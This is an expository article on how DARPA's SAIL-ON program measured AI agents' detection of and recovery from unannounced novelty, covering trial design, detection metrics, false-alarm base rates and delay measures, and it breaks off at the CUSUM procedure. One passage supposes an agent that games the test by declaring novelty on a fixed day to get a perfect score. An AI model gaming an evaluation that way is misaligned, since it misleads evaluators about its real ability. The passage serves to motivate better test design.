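# Measuring how agents detect novelty and recover from it in open-world tests

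## The SAIL-ON program and how its trials worked

An open-world test changes an artificial-intelligence (AI) agent's task partway through, without warning, and scores how soon the agent detects the change and how well it performs afterwards. The change may be a new rule in a board game, an object that behaves differently, or an opponent with an unfamiliar strategy. The fullest set of such scores came from Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023.

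Most AI systems assume a closed world, in which their designers or training data have covered all the rules, categories and conditions they will meet in use. In an open world this assumption can fail at any time, and the system then keeps applying methods that no longer fit until someone retrains it.

Ted Senator, the program's manager, explained the aim with a chess example in DARPA's launch announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). Suppose that in the middle of a game rooks began to move like bishops, or the goal changed to capturing all the opponent's pawns. An AI player would have to recognise that the world had changed (detection), work out how (characterisation), adjust its behaviour (accommodation) and then update its model of the world.

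### What counts as novelty

DARPA's call for research proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". In The Conversation, a University of Southern California researcher whose team built one of the test environments gave an example from Monopoly in which players who pass Go pay a wealth tax instead of collecting $200. An agent that spends all its cash on property has assumed that passing Go will bring in money. In perception, the standard example is an image classifier shown a species of animal absent from its training data. A closed-world classifier will label the new animal as one of the species it was trained on.

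Because the definition refers to assumptions, novelty depends on the agent as well as on the world. A larger chessboard is novel to a program that assumes eight columns, but much less novel to one trained on boards of many sizes.

SAIL-ON researchers narrowed the idea of novelty further in practice. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a "sudden, unannounced, and persistent change" in the entities of the environment and their behaviour. Persistence separates novelty from an anomaly, which is an isolated odd data point, and suddenness separates it from concept drift, where the data shift gradually, leaving time to retrain.

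Two questions about what counts as a novelty remained unsettled. The first is whether a change must do harm. *Introduction to open-world AI*, the organisers' retrospective by Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), describes open-world changes as ones that degrade an agent's performance. Yet one of the smart-home novelties only switches on extra sensors, which does not hurt an unadapted agent and gives an adaptive one a chance to improve. In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, an agent team at Smart Information Flow Technologies, take a wider view and count some novelties as opportunities, some as impediments and some as irrelevant. The second question is whether a new goal counts as a novelty. Senator's chess example includes a new objective, whereas Musliner and colleagues place novelties in the domain and exclude new goals. Neither disagreement matters much for detection scores,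 but the question of harm matters a great deal for recovery scores, since an agent cannot recover from a change that did it no damage.

### Who built what

DARPA announced SAIL-ON on 14 February 2019 and issued the solicitation a month later, planning 42 months of work in phases of 18, 12 and 12 months. It split the work into three technical areas that ran in parallel. Teams in Novelty Characterization and Generation built the test domains, each with a novelty generator, software that produces altered versions of the domain. Teams in Open World Capabilities built the agents. DARPA assigned Evaluation and Transition to a government team, which was to verify the agents independently and run a final test on a military problem. According to Holder and colleagues, DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams (those that built the domains and generators).

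SAIL-ON's main methodological commitment was to separate the teams that developed agents from the teams that designed environments for testing them. In earlier work, the same researchers had often designed both the agent and the novelty, so the novelty was never truly unanticipated. In its solicitation, DARPA listed this as one of the faults of existing research. An organisation could bid for both kinds of work, but each team did only one. DARPA also told the environment designers to make their novelties hard for agents and their developers to predict, and preferred generators that produce unpredictable changes to ones that pick from a fixed list.

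Musliner and colleagues, writing from the agent team's side, describe the result as a single-blind evaluation on "unrevealed" novelties. The simulation developers deliberately shared a very small set of example novelties of different types, and agent teams could build their own novelty generators for practice. The secrecy affected how agents were designed. OTACON, the agent in the smart-home study, included components for handling new categories of activity because its developers did not know that the test would never add any. The secrecy also complicates peer review, since outsiders cannot easily check results on hidden novelties.

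As its other safeguard, DARPA required each agent to face several domains, so that a team could not succeed by engineering for one game. The solicitation asked for evaluation in multiple domains, but not all. By the end of the program, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in SAIL-ON's classification, in three domains plus the military one. Three major evaluations led up to this, each adding novelty types and domains.

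The domains fall into two groups, and the difference affects what an agent can do about a surprise. In the interactive domains the agent acts and sees the consequences, so it can experiment:

- Angry Birds, in a research clone of the physics puzzle game, where the agent launches birds at pigs sheltered by blocks. Novelties include a floating pig and a changed physical property of stone.
- CartPole, a control problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.
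- Minecraft, in a version named Polycraft. In one novelty an axe makes it cheaper to break trees into logs, but crafting the axe from scratch costs more than it can save in a game, so the right response depends on whether the agent already holds one.
- Monopoly.
- ViZDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter Doom.

In the perceptual domains, image recognition and activity recognition, the agent labels the input it receives and cannot act to gather more information. One example is the smart-home test, in which the agent uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to identify which of 11 activities, such as cooking or taking medicine, the resident is doing. The novelties in this test include visitors in the home and a room whose sensors stop working.

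*Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a military scenario in which an AI-controlled fighter jet attacks an ammunition store defended by surface-to-air missile sites. The jet's side estimates the missiles' range and uses that estimate to map the risky airspace. In one novelty, the missiles' actual range is longer than estimated. This is perhaps the clearest illustration of the definition, because the agent's own map shows the assumption that the novelty violates.

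### What the solicitation asked teams to measure

In its solicitation, DARPA called for separate metrics for identifying a novelty and for responding to it. Evaluators would plot whether the agent had correctly identified that a change occurred, and how effective its actions were, against the number of examples of the novel situation it had met. Those examples might be chess moves since the objective changed, or poker hands since sevens became wild. Proposers had to set and justify target and stretch goals for these metrics, and DARPA planned to use mid-term evaluations to revise any that proved too ambitious.

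Counting novel examples, rather than hours or computing power, fits the problem because the agent has little chance to practice. A reinforcement-learning system that needs a million practice games to recover has not solved it. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses as the program began, includes the same restriction in its definition of the task. The agent starts with adequate expertise, gets limited experience of an environment that has suddenly changed, and must find when the change happened and what revised expertise will restore acceptable performance.

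Langley also sketched how to plot the results. His "novelty response curve" shows performance over time and marks when evaluators introduce each novelty, so a run with several novelties gives a scalloped line of drops and recoveries. He recommended averaging over tens of trials rather than relying on one long run. He also thought evaluators should introduce novelty at random times so that the agent can't anticipate it, but he saw that drops at different times blur together when averaged. Stretching or shrinking the runs to line them up would destroy the information about how fast the agent adapts. The program dealt with this by putting a single lasting novelty in each trial. In the smart-home study, Holder and colleagues shift the curves sideways until the moments of change line up, which preserves the pace of recovery.

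### One trial, step by step

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, gives the fullest description of the procedure, and the numbers below come from their experiment. The team is from the Australian National University, which built the Angry Birds domain, and the US Naval Research Laboratory.

Before any trial, the agent trains on unchanged instances of the domain and sees none from the novel version. An instance is one unit of the task, here one Angry Birds level.

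The trial then opens with another 10 to 20 unchanged levels, and the agent does not know how many there will be. It plays the levels in a fixed order and gets one attempt at each, so it cannot replay a level or skip ahead to look for changes.

At a point hidden from the agent, the evaluators switch to the novel version. SAIL-ON participants called this pushing the "red button". The agent gets no signal of the switch apart from whatever the novelty changes in its input, and some novelties are invisible until the agent acts. For example, a block of stone with new physical properties may look the same until a bird hits it.

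From then on, every level contains the same novelty. Pinto and colleagues ran 100 novel levels per trial. The smart-home trials are longer, at 200 simulated days, and the change comes at a random point between day 30 and day 50. Recovery can be measured because the novelty persists. An agent that works out the new physics on the fifth novel level has 95 more levels in which to use what it learned.

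After each level, both before and after the switch, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred. The agent also supplies a detection threshold, and any estimate above it counts as a declaration of novelty. For example, if an agent with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 0.04, 0.07 and 0.05 on the last three unchanged levels, and 0.21, 0.38 and 0.72 on the first three novel ones, it has declared novelty on the third novel level. Had it output 0.55 on any unchanged level, it would have raised a false alarm, and the trial would have failed despite the later correct estimate.

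Pinto and colleagues assume that the estimate crosses the threshold once and stays above it, since agents know that at most one change happens per trial. In practice, an agent's estimate may fall back below the threshold, so the paper proposes a stricter variant that credits a detection only if every estimate from the change to the end of the trial is above the threshold.

After each trial, the evaluators reset the agent to its initial state, so it can learn freely during a trial but carries nothing over to the next. Without the reset, a second trial with the same floating pig would test the agent's memory of the pig, and the order of trials would affect the scores.

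The cycle then repeats with a new switching point. Pinto and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties, or 900 trials per agent. The smart-home study ran 90 trials for each of its eight novelty types, 30 at each of three difficulty levels.

Accounts of the procedure differ in ways that affect the scores. Every trial in the Angry Birds experiment contains a change, while Musliner and colleagues report that the red button came only "in some trials". An agent that knows a change is certain can declare novelty on weaker evidence late in a trial than an agent that may be facing an unchanged trial. The smart-home paper by Holder and colleagues also describes feedback in two ways. In one passage, the environment reports the agent's accuracy so far after every prediction, and in another, the agent gets no feedback on correctness until it has declared novelty. Under the second arrangement,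 a late declaration also hurts task performance, because the agent adapts without knowing which of its labels are wrong.

### Why a baseline agent runs alongside

A drop in an agent's score after the switch is hard to interpret on its own. The Monopoly team's article gives the example of an AI that wins 80% of its games before a rule change and 25% after it, and concludes that the AI has a lot of room to improve. That is likely, but the new rule may also have made the game harder for anyone to win.

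SAIL-ON therefore ran the same trials with a baseline agent that was strong in the unchanged domain but had no mechanism for handling novelty. The solicitation accepted only domains for which a capable AI already existed, so that such a baseline would be available. If the baseline also won 80% of games before the change but only 10% afterwards, the tested agent's 25% is a considerable achievement. If the baseline still won 40% afterwards, the tested agent's attempts to adapt probably lowered its win rate. The program's formulas for recovery use the baseline's performance before the novelty as the standard for normal performance, and its performance afterwards as the measure of what happens without adaptation.

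Pinto and colleagues explain why one of these comparisons is not enough on its own. Some novelties raise the best achievable score above the baseline's normal level, some lower it, and some leave it about the same. An agent can therefore beat the baseline's normal level without adapting if the novelty raises the achievable score, or adapt very well and still fall short if the novelty lowers it.

The choice of baseline is a judgement, and it affects the scores. Angry Birds had no clear best agent, so Pinto and colleagues averaged the performance of three entrants from an annual competition. The smart-home baseline is a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees. OTACON also uses a random forest, but its developers tuned it further, so it beat the baseline in some cases before any novelty appeared. Part of its lead afterwards may therefore come from ordinary tuning.

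Beating the baseline does not prove that an agent adapted, either. Holder and colleagues found that some agents were robust because their approach did not depend on the details that the novelty changed, so their performance hardly changed. Musliner and colleagues noticed that their own Angry Birds agent would have got past some of the obstructive novelties it failed on if its behaviour had been a little random, without detecting the novelty or making a targeted response.

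### System detection and given detection

The trial described so far makes it hard to judge accommodation separately from detection. An agent that performs badly after the change may have missed it, or may have detected it but had no good response. The solicitation let proposers state that their system needed to be told that a change had occurred, or even what level of change to expect, but they also had to explain how they would minimise such needs.

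The program's software for testing vision agents, Sail-On Client, has two experimental conditions, described in its documentation, *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*. In both, the agent receives images or videos in small batches and scores each item against the known classes plus one extra class for "unknown". Under system detection, also called "without red light", the agent must decide whether novelty has appeared. Under given detection, or "with red light", the evaluators give the agent the identifier of the image or video at which the novelty begins, so the agent only has to classify the items well.

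The red light signals when novelty begins, but not which items are novel. An agent that knows novelty starts at image 400 must still work out which later images show an unknown class. The difference between its classification scores with and without the red light estimates how much late or missed detection lowers its score.

The formal definitions in Sail-On Client's *Program Metrics* label every set of results with the condition, the novelty level, the domain and the two agents compared. The domains listed there are all perceptual: visual classification, document transcription and activity recognition. Pinto and colleagues describe only unannounced changes for Angry Birds. A score from a given-detection test is therefore not comparable with one from the games, where the agent had to find the change unaided.

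## Correct detections and false alarms

Evaluators score detection in each trial by comparing the instance at which they introduced the novelty with the instance, if any, at which the agent first declared one. If the agent first declares novelty at or after its introduction, the trial is a correctly detected trial (CDT). If it does so earlier, the trial is a false-positive trial. If it never declares novelty, the trial is a missed trial.

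Pinto and colleagues build their formulas from two counts. For a trial $t$, $FP_t$ is the number of unchanged instances on which the agent's estimate exceeds its threshold, and $TP_t$ is the number of novel instances on which it does. For a set $T$ of trials,

$$CDT = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}\,[FP_t = 0 \text{ and } TP_t > 0]$$

$$FP\% = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}\,[FP_t > 0]$$

$$Missed = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}\,[FP_t = 0 \text{ and } TP_t = 0]$$

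Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first and second formulas are theirs, and they call the second quantity "wrongly detected trials". Holder and colleagues define the same quantity as the fraction of trials with at least one false positive. Neither paper has a formula for missed trials, so a reader must subtract the other two shares from 100% to find their share.

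The distinction between false alarms and missed novelties usually matters, though Pinto and colleagues make reporting the false-positive share optional, for cases where it does. A CDT of 60% could describe an agent that raises false alarms in 40% of trials or one that raises none but misses 40% of the novelties, and the two need different repairs.

The subtraction only works if every trial contains a novelty. In a trial without one, an agent that reports no novelty is correct, but both its counts are zero, so the third formula classifies the trial as missed. Evaluators who include such trials therefore have to score them separately.

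### Why ordinary classification measures fail

Alternatively, evaluators can treat each instance as a classification problem, with the labels "novel" and "unchanged", and apply the standard measures. Accuracy is the share of all instances that the agent labels correctly. Recall is the share of novel instances that it labels novel, and precision is the share of its "novel" labels that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of unchanged instances that the agent labels unchanged.

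In a trial with 40 unchanged instances followed by 100 novel ones, an agent that reports novelty on every instance gets an accuracy of 100/140, or 71%, while an agent that never reports novelty gets 40/140, or 29%. If the trial had 100 unchanged instances and 40 novel ones, the two scores would swap. Neither agent can tell novel instances from unchanged ones, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the proportion of novel instances in the trial.

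Balanced accuracy removes this effect. The first agent is right on all the novel instances and none of the unchanged ones, so it scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The second is right on none of the novel instances and all of the unchanged ones, so it also scores 0.5. Pinto and colleagues object that a good measure should give both agents 0, because neither detected the change. Even if we treat 0.5 as the chance level, the scale barely separates a slow success from a complete failure, because an agent that correctly detects the novelty on the last of the 100 novel instances scores only 0.505.

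Accuracy also depends on when a false alarm starts. Suppose an agent raises a false alarm and keeps it up for the rest of the trial. Its accuracy is 71% if the alarm starts at unchanged instance 1 and 99% if it starts at instance 40. CDT treats these two mistakes the same, and Pinto and colleagues argue that they are equally bad, since the agent could not have known how many unchanged instances were left.

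In their Angry Birds experiment with two agents, A and B, the rate of correct detections differed widely from recall. On one novelty, Agent A made no correct detections in 50 trials and raised false alarms in 10% of them, yet its recall was 0.10. The equal false alarm rate and recall suggest that Agent A kept reporting novelty after each false alarm, so it was credited with recognising every novel level in those trials and none in the others. On a different novelty, Agent B correctly detected the change in 54% of trials with no false alarms, yet its recall was only 0.04.

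High precision can also be misleading. On another novelty, Agent A raised a false alarm in 16% of trials but had a precision of 0.99, because a few wrongly flagged levels barely lower precision when there are 100 novel ones. Precision is undefined for a trial without any alarms, because computing it requires dividing zero by zero. Agent B correctly detected one novelty in 96% of its 50 trials and raised a false alarm in 2%. It raised no alarm in the one remaining trial, which left its average precision undefined.

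Agent B's low recall still gives some information about how long its alarms lasted. In the trials it got right, Agent B needed an average of 52.89 novel levels before its first alarm. If it had then kept the alarm up, it would have flagged about 47 of the 100 novel levels in 54% of trials, for a recall of about 0.25. Its actual recall was 0.04, which implies that its estimate soon fell back below the threshold. A CDT of 54% can therefore consist largely of brief alarms. The same arithmetic works well where the alarm held. On its best novelty, Agent B had a CDT of 100% and a delay of 4.30 levels, which predicts a recall of 0.957, and the reported value is 0.96.

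The stricter variant of CDT, which requires every estimate after the change to be above the threshold, would expose such cases. But taken literally, it fails any agent that needs even one novel instance to notice the change. A workable version would apply this requirement only from the agent's first correct alarm onward.

### Five trials worked through

A hypothetical agent goes through five trials, each with 40 unchanged instances followed by 100 novel ones, so the novelty begins at instance 41.

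| Trial | What the agent does | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares novelty after missing 2 novel instances | 98.6% | 0.99 | Correct detection |
| 2 | Declares novelty after missing 10 novel instances | 92.9% | 0.95 | Correct detection |
| 3 | Declares novelty at unchanged instance 30 and keeps declaring it | 92.1% | 0.86 | False positive |
| 4 | Never declares novelty | 28.6% | 0.50 | Missed |
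| 5 | Declares novelty on the first novel instance | 100% | 1.00 | Correct detection |

Three of the five trials are correct detections, so CDT is 60%. The false-positive share is 20% and the missed share is 20%.

Trials 2 and 3 have almost the same accuracy. In trial 2 the agent was wrong on 10 instances because it was slow to detect the change, and in trial 3 it was wrong on 11 because it declared a change that had not happened. Accuracy alone doesn't show which error the agent tends to make, which matters when deciding whether to trust its alarms.

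### The printed formula and the code

Not every published definition gives 60%. In its description of the program's metrics, Sail-On Client states a formula that uses only the instances after the switch. The notation is loose, but it most naturally means that a trial counts as correctly detected if the agent labels at least one of those instances as novel. In terms of the counts above, this definition requires $TP_t > 0$ but not $FP_t = 0$.

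Trial 3 passes this test because the agent was still declaring novelty when the novelty arrived. The formula therefore counts the trial as correctly detected, and CDT rises to 80%. The same documentation has a separate formula for false-positive trials that also counts trial 3, so the three shares add up to 120%. An agent that reported novelty from the first instance of every trial would have a CDT of 100% and a false-positive share of 100%.

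The software follows the stricter rule. Sail-On Client's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.image_classification* compares the position at which the agent detected a change with the position at which novelty begins. A trial is a correct detection if the agent's position is at or after the true one and before the end of the test, and it is "early" if the agent's position comes first. In trial 3 the agent's position is 30 and the true one is 41, so the code marks the trial as early and CDT is 60%. Sail-On Client's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.document_transcription* uses the same rule. The rule also matches the definition by Holder and colleagues, which counts a detection only if it comes after the novelty is introduced.

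The most likely explanation is careless notation on the documentation page rather than a real disagreement in the program. But anyone who reimplements the metric from the printed formula will get higher CDT scores for agents that raise false alarms, and those scores will not be comparable with the program's.

In the code, the detection labels mark every image after the first novel one as coming from a changed world, even if it shows a familiar class. If an agent mistakes a picture of a known animal for something new, the mistake therefore counts as a correct detection if it happens after the first novel image appears, and as a false alarm if it happens before.

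### How the threshold moves the outcome

All these outcomes depend on the detection threshold. In the procedure by Pinto and colleagues, the agent sets its own threshold. Sail-On Client's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics* instead applies nine thresholds, from 0.175 to 0.9, and finds the position of the agent's first alarm at each.

The same estimates can produce a false positive, a correct detection or a miss, depending on the threshold. Suppose an agent's estimate peaks at 0.20 during the unchanged instances, then rises to 0.21, 0.38 and 0.72 on the first three novel instances and stays at 0.72. At a threshold of 0.175, this is a false-positive trial. The agent correctly detects the novelty on the second novel instance at thresholds of 0.225 and 0.3, and on the third at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.8 and 0.9, it misses the novelty.

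A low threshold therefore lowers the missed share, raises the false-positive share and shortens the delay. CDT falls when the threshold is too low or too high, so it will usually be highest at an intermediate threshold. That threshold depends on the domain and on how noisy the agent's estimates are.

Letting an agent choose its own threshold tests how well it can judge the reliability of its estimates, as it must in use. Scoring it at nine thresholds measures how well those estimates separate changed from unchanged worlds, whatever threshold the developers would have picked. But the best of the nine scores overstates what the agent would have achieved with a threshold fixed in advance.

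### What the scores owe to trial length

Pinto and colleagues claim that their detection measures do not depend on the length of the trial or on the numbers of unchanged and novel instances. This is true in the sense that the formulas contain no instance counts, so a false alarm has the same effect on the score whether it lasts for one instance or eleven.

A false alarm is more likely when a trial has more unchanged instances before the novelty. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each unchanged instance, independently of the others. The chance of no false alarm over $m$ unchanged instances is $0.995^m$, which is 82% for 40 instances and 37% for 200. The same agent's false-positive share rises from 18% to 63% because the evaluators waited longer before introducing the novelty.

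The program's domains differ enough for this to matter. This agent would have a false-positive share of 5% to 10% in the Angry Birds trials, which have 10 to 20 unchanged levels, and 14% to 22% in the smart-home trials, which have 30 to 50 unchanged days. A reader comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the agent copes worse with smart homes.

The novel part of the trial has the opposite effect, since more novel instances give the agent more chances to notice. If the agent has a chance $f$ of an alarm on each unchanged instance and a chance $d$ on each novel one, then over $m$ unchanged and $n$ novel instances

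$$\text{expected } CDT = (1-f)^m \times \left[1-(1-d)^n\right]$$

An agent that raises no false alarms and has a 1% chance of detecting each novel instance has an expected CDT of 39% over 50 novel instances and 63% over 100.

This model assumes that the chances stay constant through a trial, but Pinto and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes don't. On two novelties, Agent A raised false alarms in 11 of 100 trials, each time within the first 10 to 20 levels. In the other 89 trials, it then played 100 novel levels without raising an alarm. At a constant rate, about half of those trials should have had an alarm by chance. Agent A's false alarms seem to cluster at the start of a trial, perhaps because it has seen too few levels by then to estimate normal variation. For such an agent, a longer unchanged stretch might add few false alarms, and the claim of independence would hold up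 better.

Agent B's alarms are harder to interpret. On the novelty where it needed an average of 53 levels to raise an alarm, it may have been slow to detect the change, or its alarm may simply become more likely the longer a trial runs, with or without novelty. A control trial of 120 unchanged levels would distinguish between these explanations, but unchanged stretches of at most 20 levels are too short to do so.

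The formula also gives a chance level for CDT that is well above zero. An agent that ignores its input and raises alarms at random has $f = d$. With 40 unchanged and 100 novel instances and a 0.5% chance of an alarm per instance, its expected CDT is 32%. The best alarm rate for such an agent, about 1.2% per instance, raises this to 43%. With 15 unchanged levels and 100 novel ones, as in a typical Angry Birds trial, the best rate gives a CDT of about 64%. The agent's false-positive share would then be about 26%, which is why the two numbers should be read together.

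If an agent's developers had learned that the smart-home change always comes between day 30 and day 50, the agent could declare novelty on day 51 of every trial, whatever its sensors showed. Its CDT would be 100% and its false-positive share zero, and only its delay would look unimpressive. The evaluators hide the switching point, which makes this harder, but a surer defence is to include trials in which nothing changes, because the agent would raise a false alarm in every one of them.

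### A share of trials and a rate per instance

The false-positive share is the fraction of trials that a false alarm spoils, while a false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unchanged instance. Pinto and colleagues considered the activity monitoring operating characteristic, which plots how fast a system detects events against its false-alarm rate. They chose the share instead because they cared whether a trial contained a false alarm, not how often false alarms occurred. The share makes sense within one experiment, where every agent faces trials of the same length, but it does not allow comparisons between experiments or predictions about use outside them.

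To calculate a false-alarm rate from trial results, an evaluator counts the unchanged instances the agent went through in each trial before its first false alarm, or before the switch if there was none. In the five-trial example, that is 40 in each of four trials and 30 in trial 3, or 190 in total. One false alarm in 190 instances is a rate of about 0.5%, though a single alarm is far too few to estimate the rate precisely. The calculation requires only the position of each first alarm and each switch.

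Sail-On Client already computes most of what is needed. For each of the nine thresholds, the metrics code can count the correct and incorrect labels on the unchanged instances alone, and the accuracy on those instances is one minus the share that the agent wrongly flagged. In the image-classification code, the developers say this calculation "really isn't useful and is just added for completion", because no true positives are possible before novelty. That is a good reason to ignore precision and recall on those instances, but the reason to measure them is to find the false positives. A false alarm that an agent keeps up for eleven instances should, however, be counted as one mistake, not eleven.

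Engineers who build threat detectors routinely distinguish two measures of false alarms. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a review for US defence and homeland-security program managers, defines the probability of a false alarm as the share of harmless items that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate as the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance. The probability suits a machine that screens cargo one item at a time, while the rate suits a vehicle that scans a road for buried bombs, because nobody can say how many places on the road correctly produced no alarm. Dividing the road into sections would give a number, but it would depend on whether each section was ten metres long or one centimetre.

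Open-world trials fall between these two cases. An Angry Birds level is a discrete item, but evaluators choose the boundaries of a "day" or a "batch of images", as well as the length of a trial. A false-alarm rate per level therefore cannot be compared with a rate per day either. To compare agents across domains, evaluators would need to express false alarms in a unit that users care about, such as alarms per month of operation.

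### Base rates

When real changes are rare, most of an agent's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Cazares gives the invented example of a cargo scanner that inspects 10,100 items, 100 of which contain a bomb. It raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 bombs and for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. These results look excellent to the developers, since the scanner catches 90% of threats and flags only 5% of harmless items. But only 90 of the 590 alarms the operators see are real, or about 15%. According to Cazares, operators in this position often respond late, ignore the alarms or switch the system off.

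The same arithmetic applies to novelty. In the five-trial example, three of the agent's four alarms (75%) were correct. That figure depends on the evaluators having put one novelty into every 140 instances. Suppose that in deployment a real change occurs once in 10,000 instances, and that the agent resets after each false alarm. With a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per instance, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real change. Even if it never misses a change, only about 2% of its alarms will be correct.

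For half of its alarms to be correct, the agent's false-alarm chance would have to be about 0.01% per instance, fifty times lower. Short trials are a poor test of whether an agent meets that standard. Over 40 unchanged instances, an agent that meets it would have a false-positive share of 0.4%, and one ten times worse would have a share of about 4%. A 4% share still looks low in a results table, but in use that agent would raise ten false alarms for each real change.

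A test can be useful even if it doesn't match the real frequency of novelty. Cazares notes that evaluators can run a test in which half the items are threats, measure how often the system catches threats and how often it flags harmless items, and then combine those rates with a separate estimate of how common threats are in practice. SAIL-ON's trials could be used the same way, since a trial with a guaranteed novelty is an efficient way to measure detection. Evaluators would first have to convert the false-positive share into a rate per instance and estimate how often the world changes in ways the agent does not expect. That frequency is hard to estimate because novelties are by definition changes that the designers did not plan for.

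Cazares also suggests letting the first alarm trigger a second, better check instead of a final verdict. In her example, the second scanner looks only at the 590 flagged items. It confirms 88 of the 90 bombs and wrongly flags 25 of the 500 harmless items, so 78% of the final alarms are real, and the two scanners together still catch 88% of all the bombs. An agent in an interactive domain could do something similar. If a stone block in Angry Birds seems to move oddly, the agent can aim another bird at stone before it declares a novelty. This should reduce false alarms but delay the declaration by a few levels.

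## Detection delay

CDT gives the same credit to an agent that notices a change after 2 games and to one that notices after 90. SAIL-ON therefore also scored how long detection took, with a measure named FN-CDT. In each correctly detected trial, evaluators count the novel instances that the agent let pass as unchanged (false negatives, or FNs) before it declared novelty, and then average the counts. If $n_t$ is the count in trial $t$ and $N_{CDT}$ is the number of correctly detected trials,

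$$\text{FN-CDT} = \frac{1}{N_{CDT}}\sum_{t \text{ correctly detected}} n_t$$

In the five-trial example above, the agent missed 2, 10 and 0 novel instances in its three correct trials, so its delay is (2 + 10 + 0)/3 = 4. An agent with no correct detections has no delay to average, and Sail-On Client reports its score as "N/A".

### Three counting rules

The formula above follows Pinto and colleagues, who call the measure the average number of instances to detect novelty. They count only the instances missed before the first alarm, so a perfect agent scores 0.

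*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a later Angry Birds testbed from largely the same group, also counts the task on which the agent detects the novelty. The best possible delay is therefore 1, and the five-trial agent would score 5. The difference matters only for fast agents, because a delay of 1 is perfect in NovPhy but one level late by the older rule.

The third rule differs more. Sail-On Client describes its measure as the distance between the novelty's introduction and the agent's declaration, but its printed formula counts every novel instance that the agent labels as unchanged, including those after the first alarm. The two agree if the alarm stays on, but if the agent's alarm in trial 1 lasted for a single instance and then lapsed, the formula would also count the 97 instances after it as misses.

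| Counting rule | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 5 | Average | Average if the alarm in trial 1 lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamage and colleagues | 3 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sail-On Client (formula) | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 36.3 |

Alarms do lapse, as Agent B's low recall in the Angry Birds experiment showed. On the novelty where it had a CDT of 54% and a delay of 53 levels, Agent B must have flagged only about 7 of the 100 novel levels in each correctly detected trial. Its delay under the Sail-On Client formula would therefore be about 93 levels.

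Which rule is better depends on what the alarm is for. If the first alarm switches the agent into a different mode of play, only that alarm matters. If an operator periodically checks whether the agent still reports a change, an alarm that lapses is nearly as bad as none. For agents with unsteady estimates, Pinto and colleagues suggest counting the instances until the agent detects the change consistently, which is a reasonable compromise.

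Because Sail-On Client defines a correct detection loosely, its printed formula most naturally includes trial 3, the false-positive trial. That trial adds no missed novel instances, so the average falls to (2 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3, and the false alarm makes the agent look faster.

### The trials that the average leaves out

FN-CDT covers only the trials in which the agent correctly detected novelty, and those tend to be the easy ones. Suppose a second agent faces the same five trials, declares novelty immediately in trial 5, where the change is most obvious, and never raises an alarm in the other four. Its delay is 0, compared with 4 for the first agent, even though it detected one novelty and the first agent detected three.

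One fix is to count each missed trial as a delay of 100, the full number of novel instances, and to leave out only the false-positive trials, which have no meaningful delay. The five-trial agent then scores (2 + 10 + 0 + 100)/4 = 28, and the agent that caught only the easy novelty scores (0 + 400)/5 = 80.

Counting missed trials reverses the order of two agents in the published results. Agent A had a delay of 31.6 levels on one novelty, and Agent B had a delay of 39.2 on another, but Agent A missed 52% of its trials and Agent B missed 24%. With misses counted as 100 levels, Agent A's delay is about 69 and Agent B's about 54. Pinto and colleagues tell readers to look at both CDT and delay. They generally prefer an agent with high CDT and a long delay to one with low CDT and a short delay, because its developers can still reduce the delay. That reasoning suits developers, but neither agent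 would help a user who needs a warning within ten games.

The penalty of 100 is arbitrary, since a missed trial shows only that detection would have taken more than 100 instances. If trials had 200 novel instances, the penalty would be 200, and the two agents in the hypothetical example would score 53 and 160. The median delay does not depend on the penalty here. The five-trial agent's four usable trials have delays of 0, 2, 10 and "over 100", so its median is 6, while the other agent's median is "over 100". Evaluators could also plot the share of trials in which the agent had detected the change after 0, 1, 2 and more novel instances. That curve would show both CDT and the delay, and any miss would keep it below 100%.

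Outside SAIL-ON, Gaudreault's (2026) University of Ottawa doctoral thesis, *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, includes a table of average delays. It leaves a cell empty when an algorithm never detected a class, so readers can at least see that a value is missing.

Trial length also limits what a moderate delay can show. If an agent has the same small chance of raising an alarm on every novel level, and its CDT is 54% over 100 levels, its alarms will come after about 43 levels on average. Agent B had that CDT and took 53 levels. On another novelty, where its CDT was 60%, the same calculation gives 42 levels and Agent B took 44. These delays add almost nothing to what CDT and trial length already imply. Agent B's delay of 4.3 levels on its best novelty, where its CDT was 100%, is much better evidence of fast detection.

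### The theory of quickest detection

A delay of 4 or 50 is easier to judge if we know the shortest delay any agent could have achieved. Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection. An observer watches a stream of data that follows one probability distribution, $P_0$, until an unknown moment and another, $P_1$, from then on. The observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it.

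The standard procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives it in this form:

1. Start a running total at 0.
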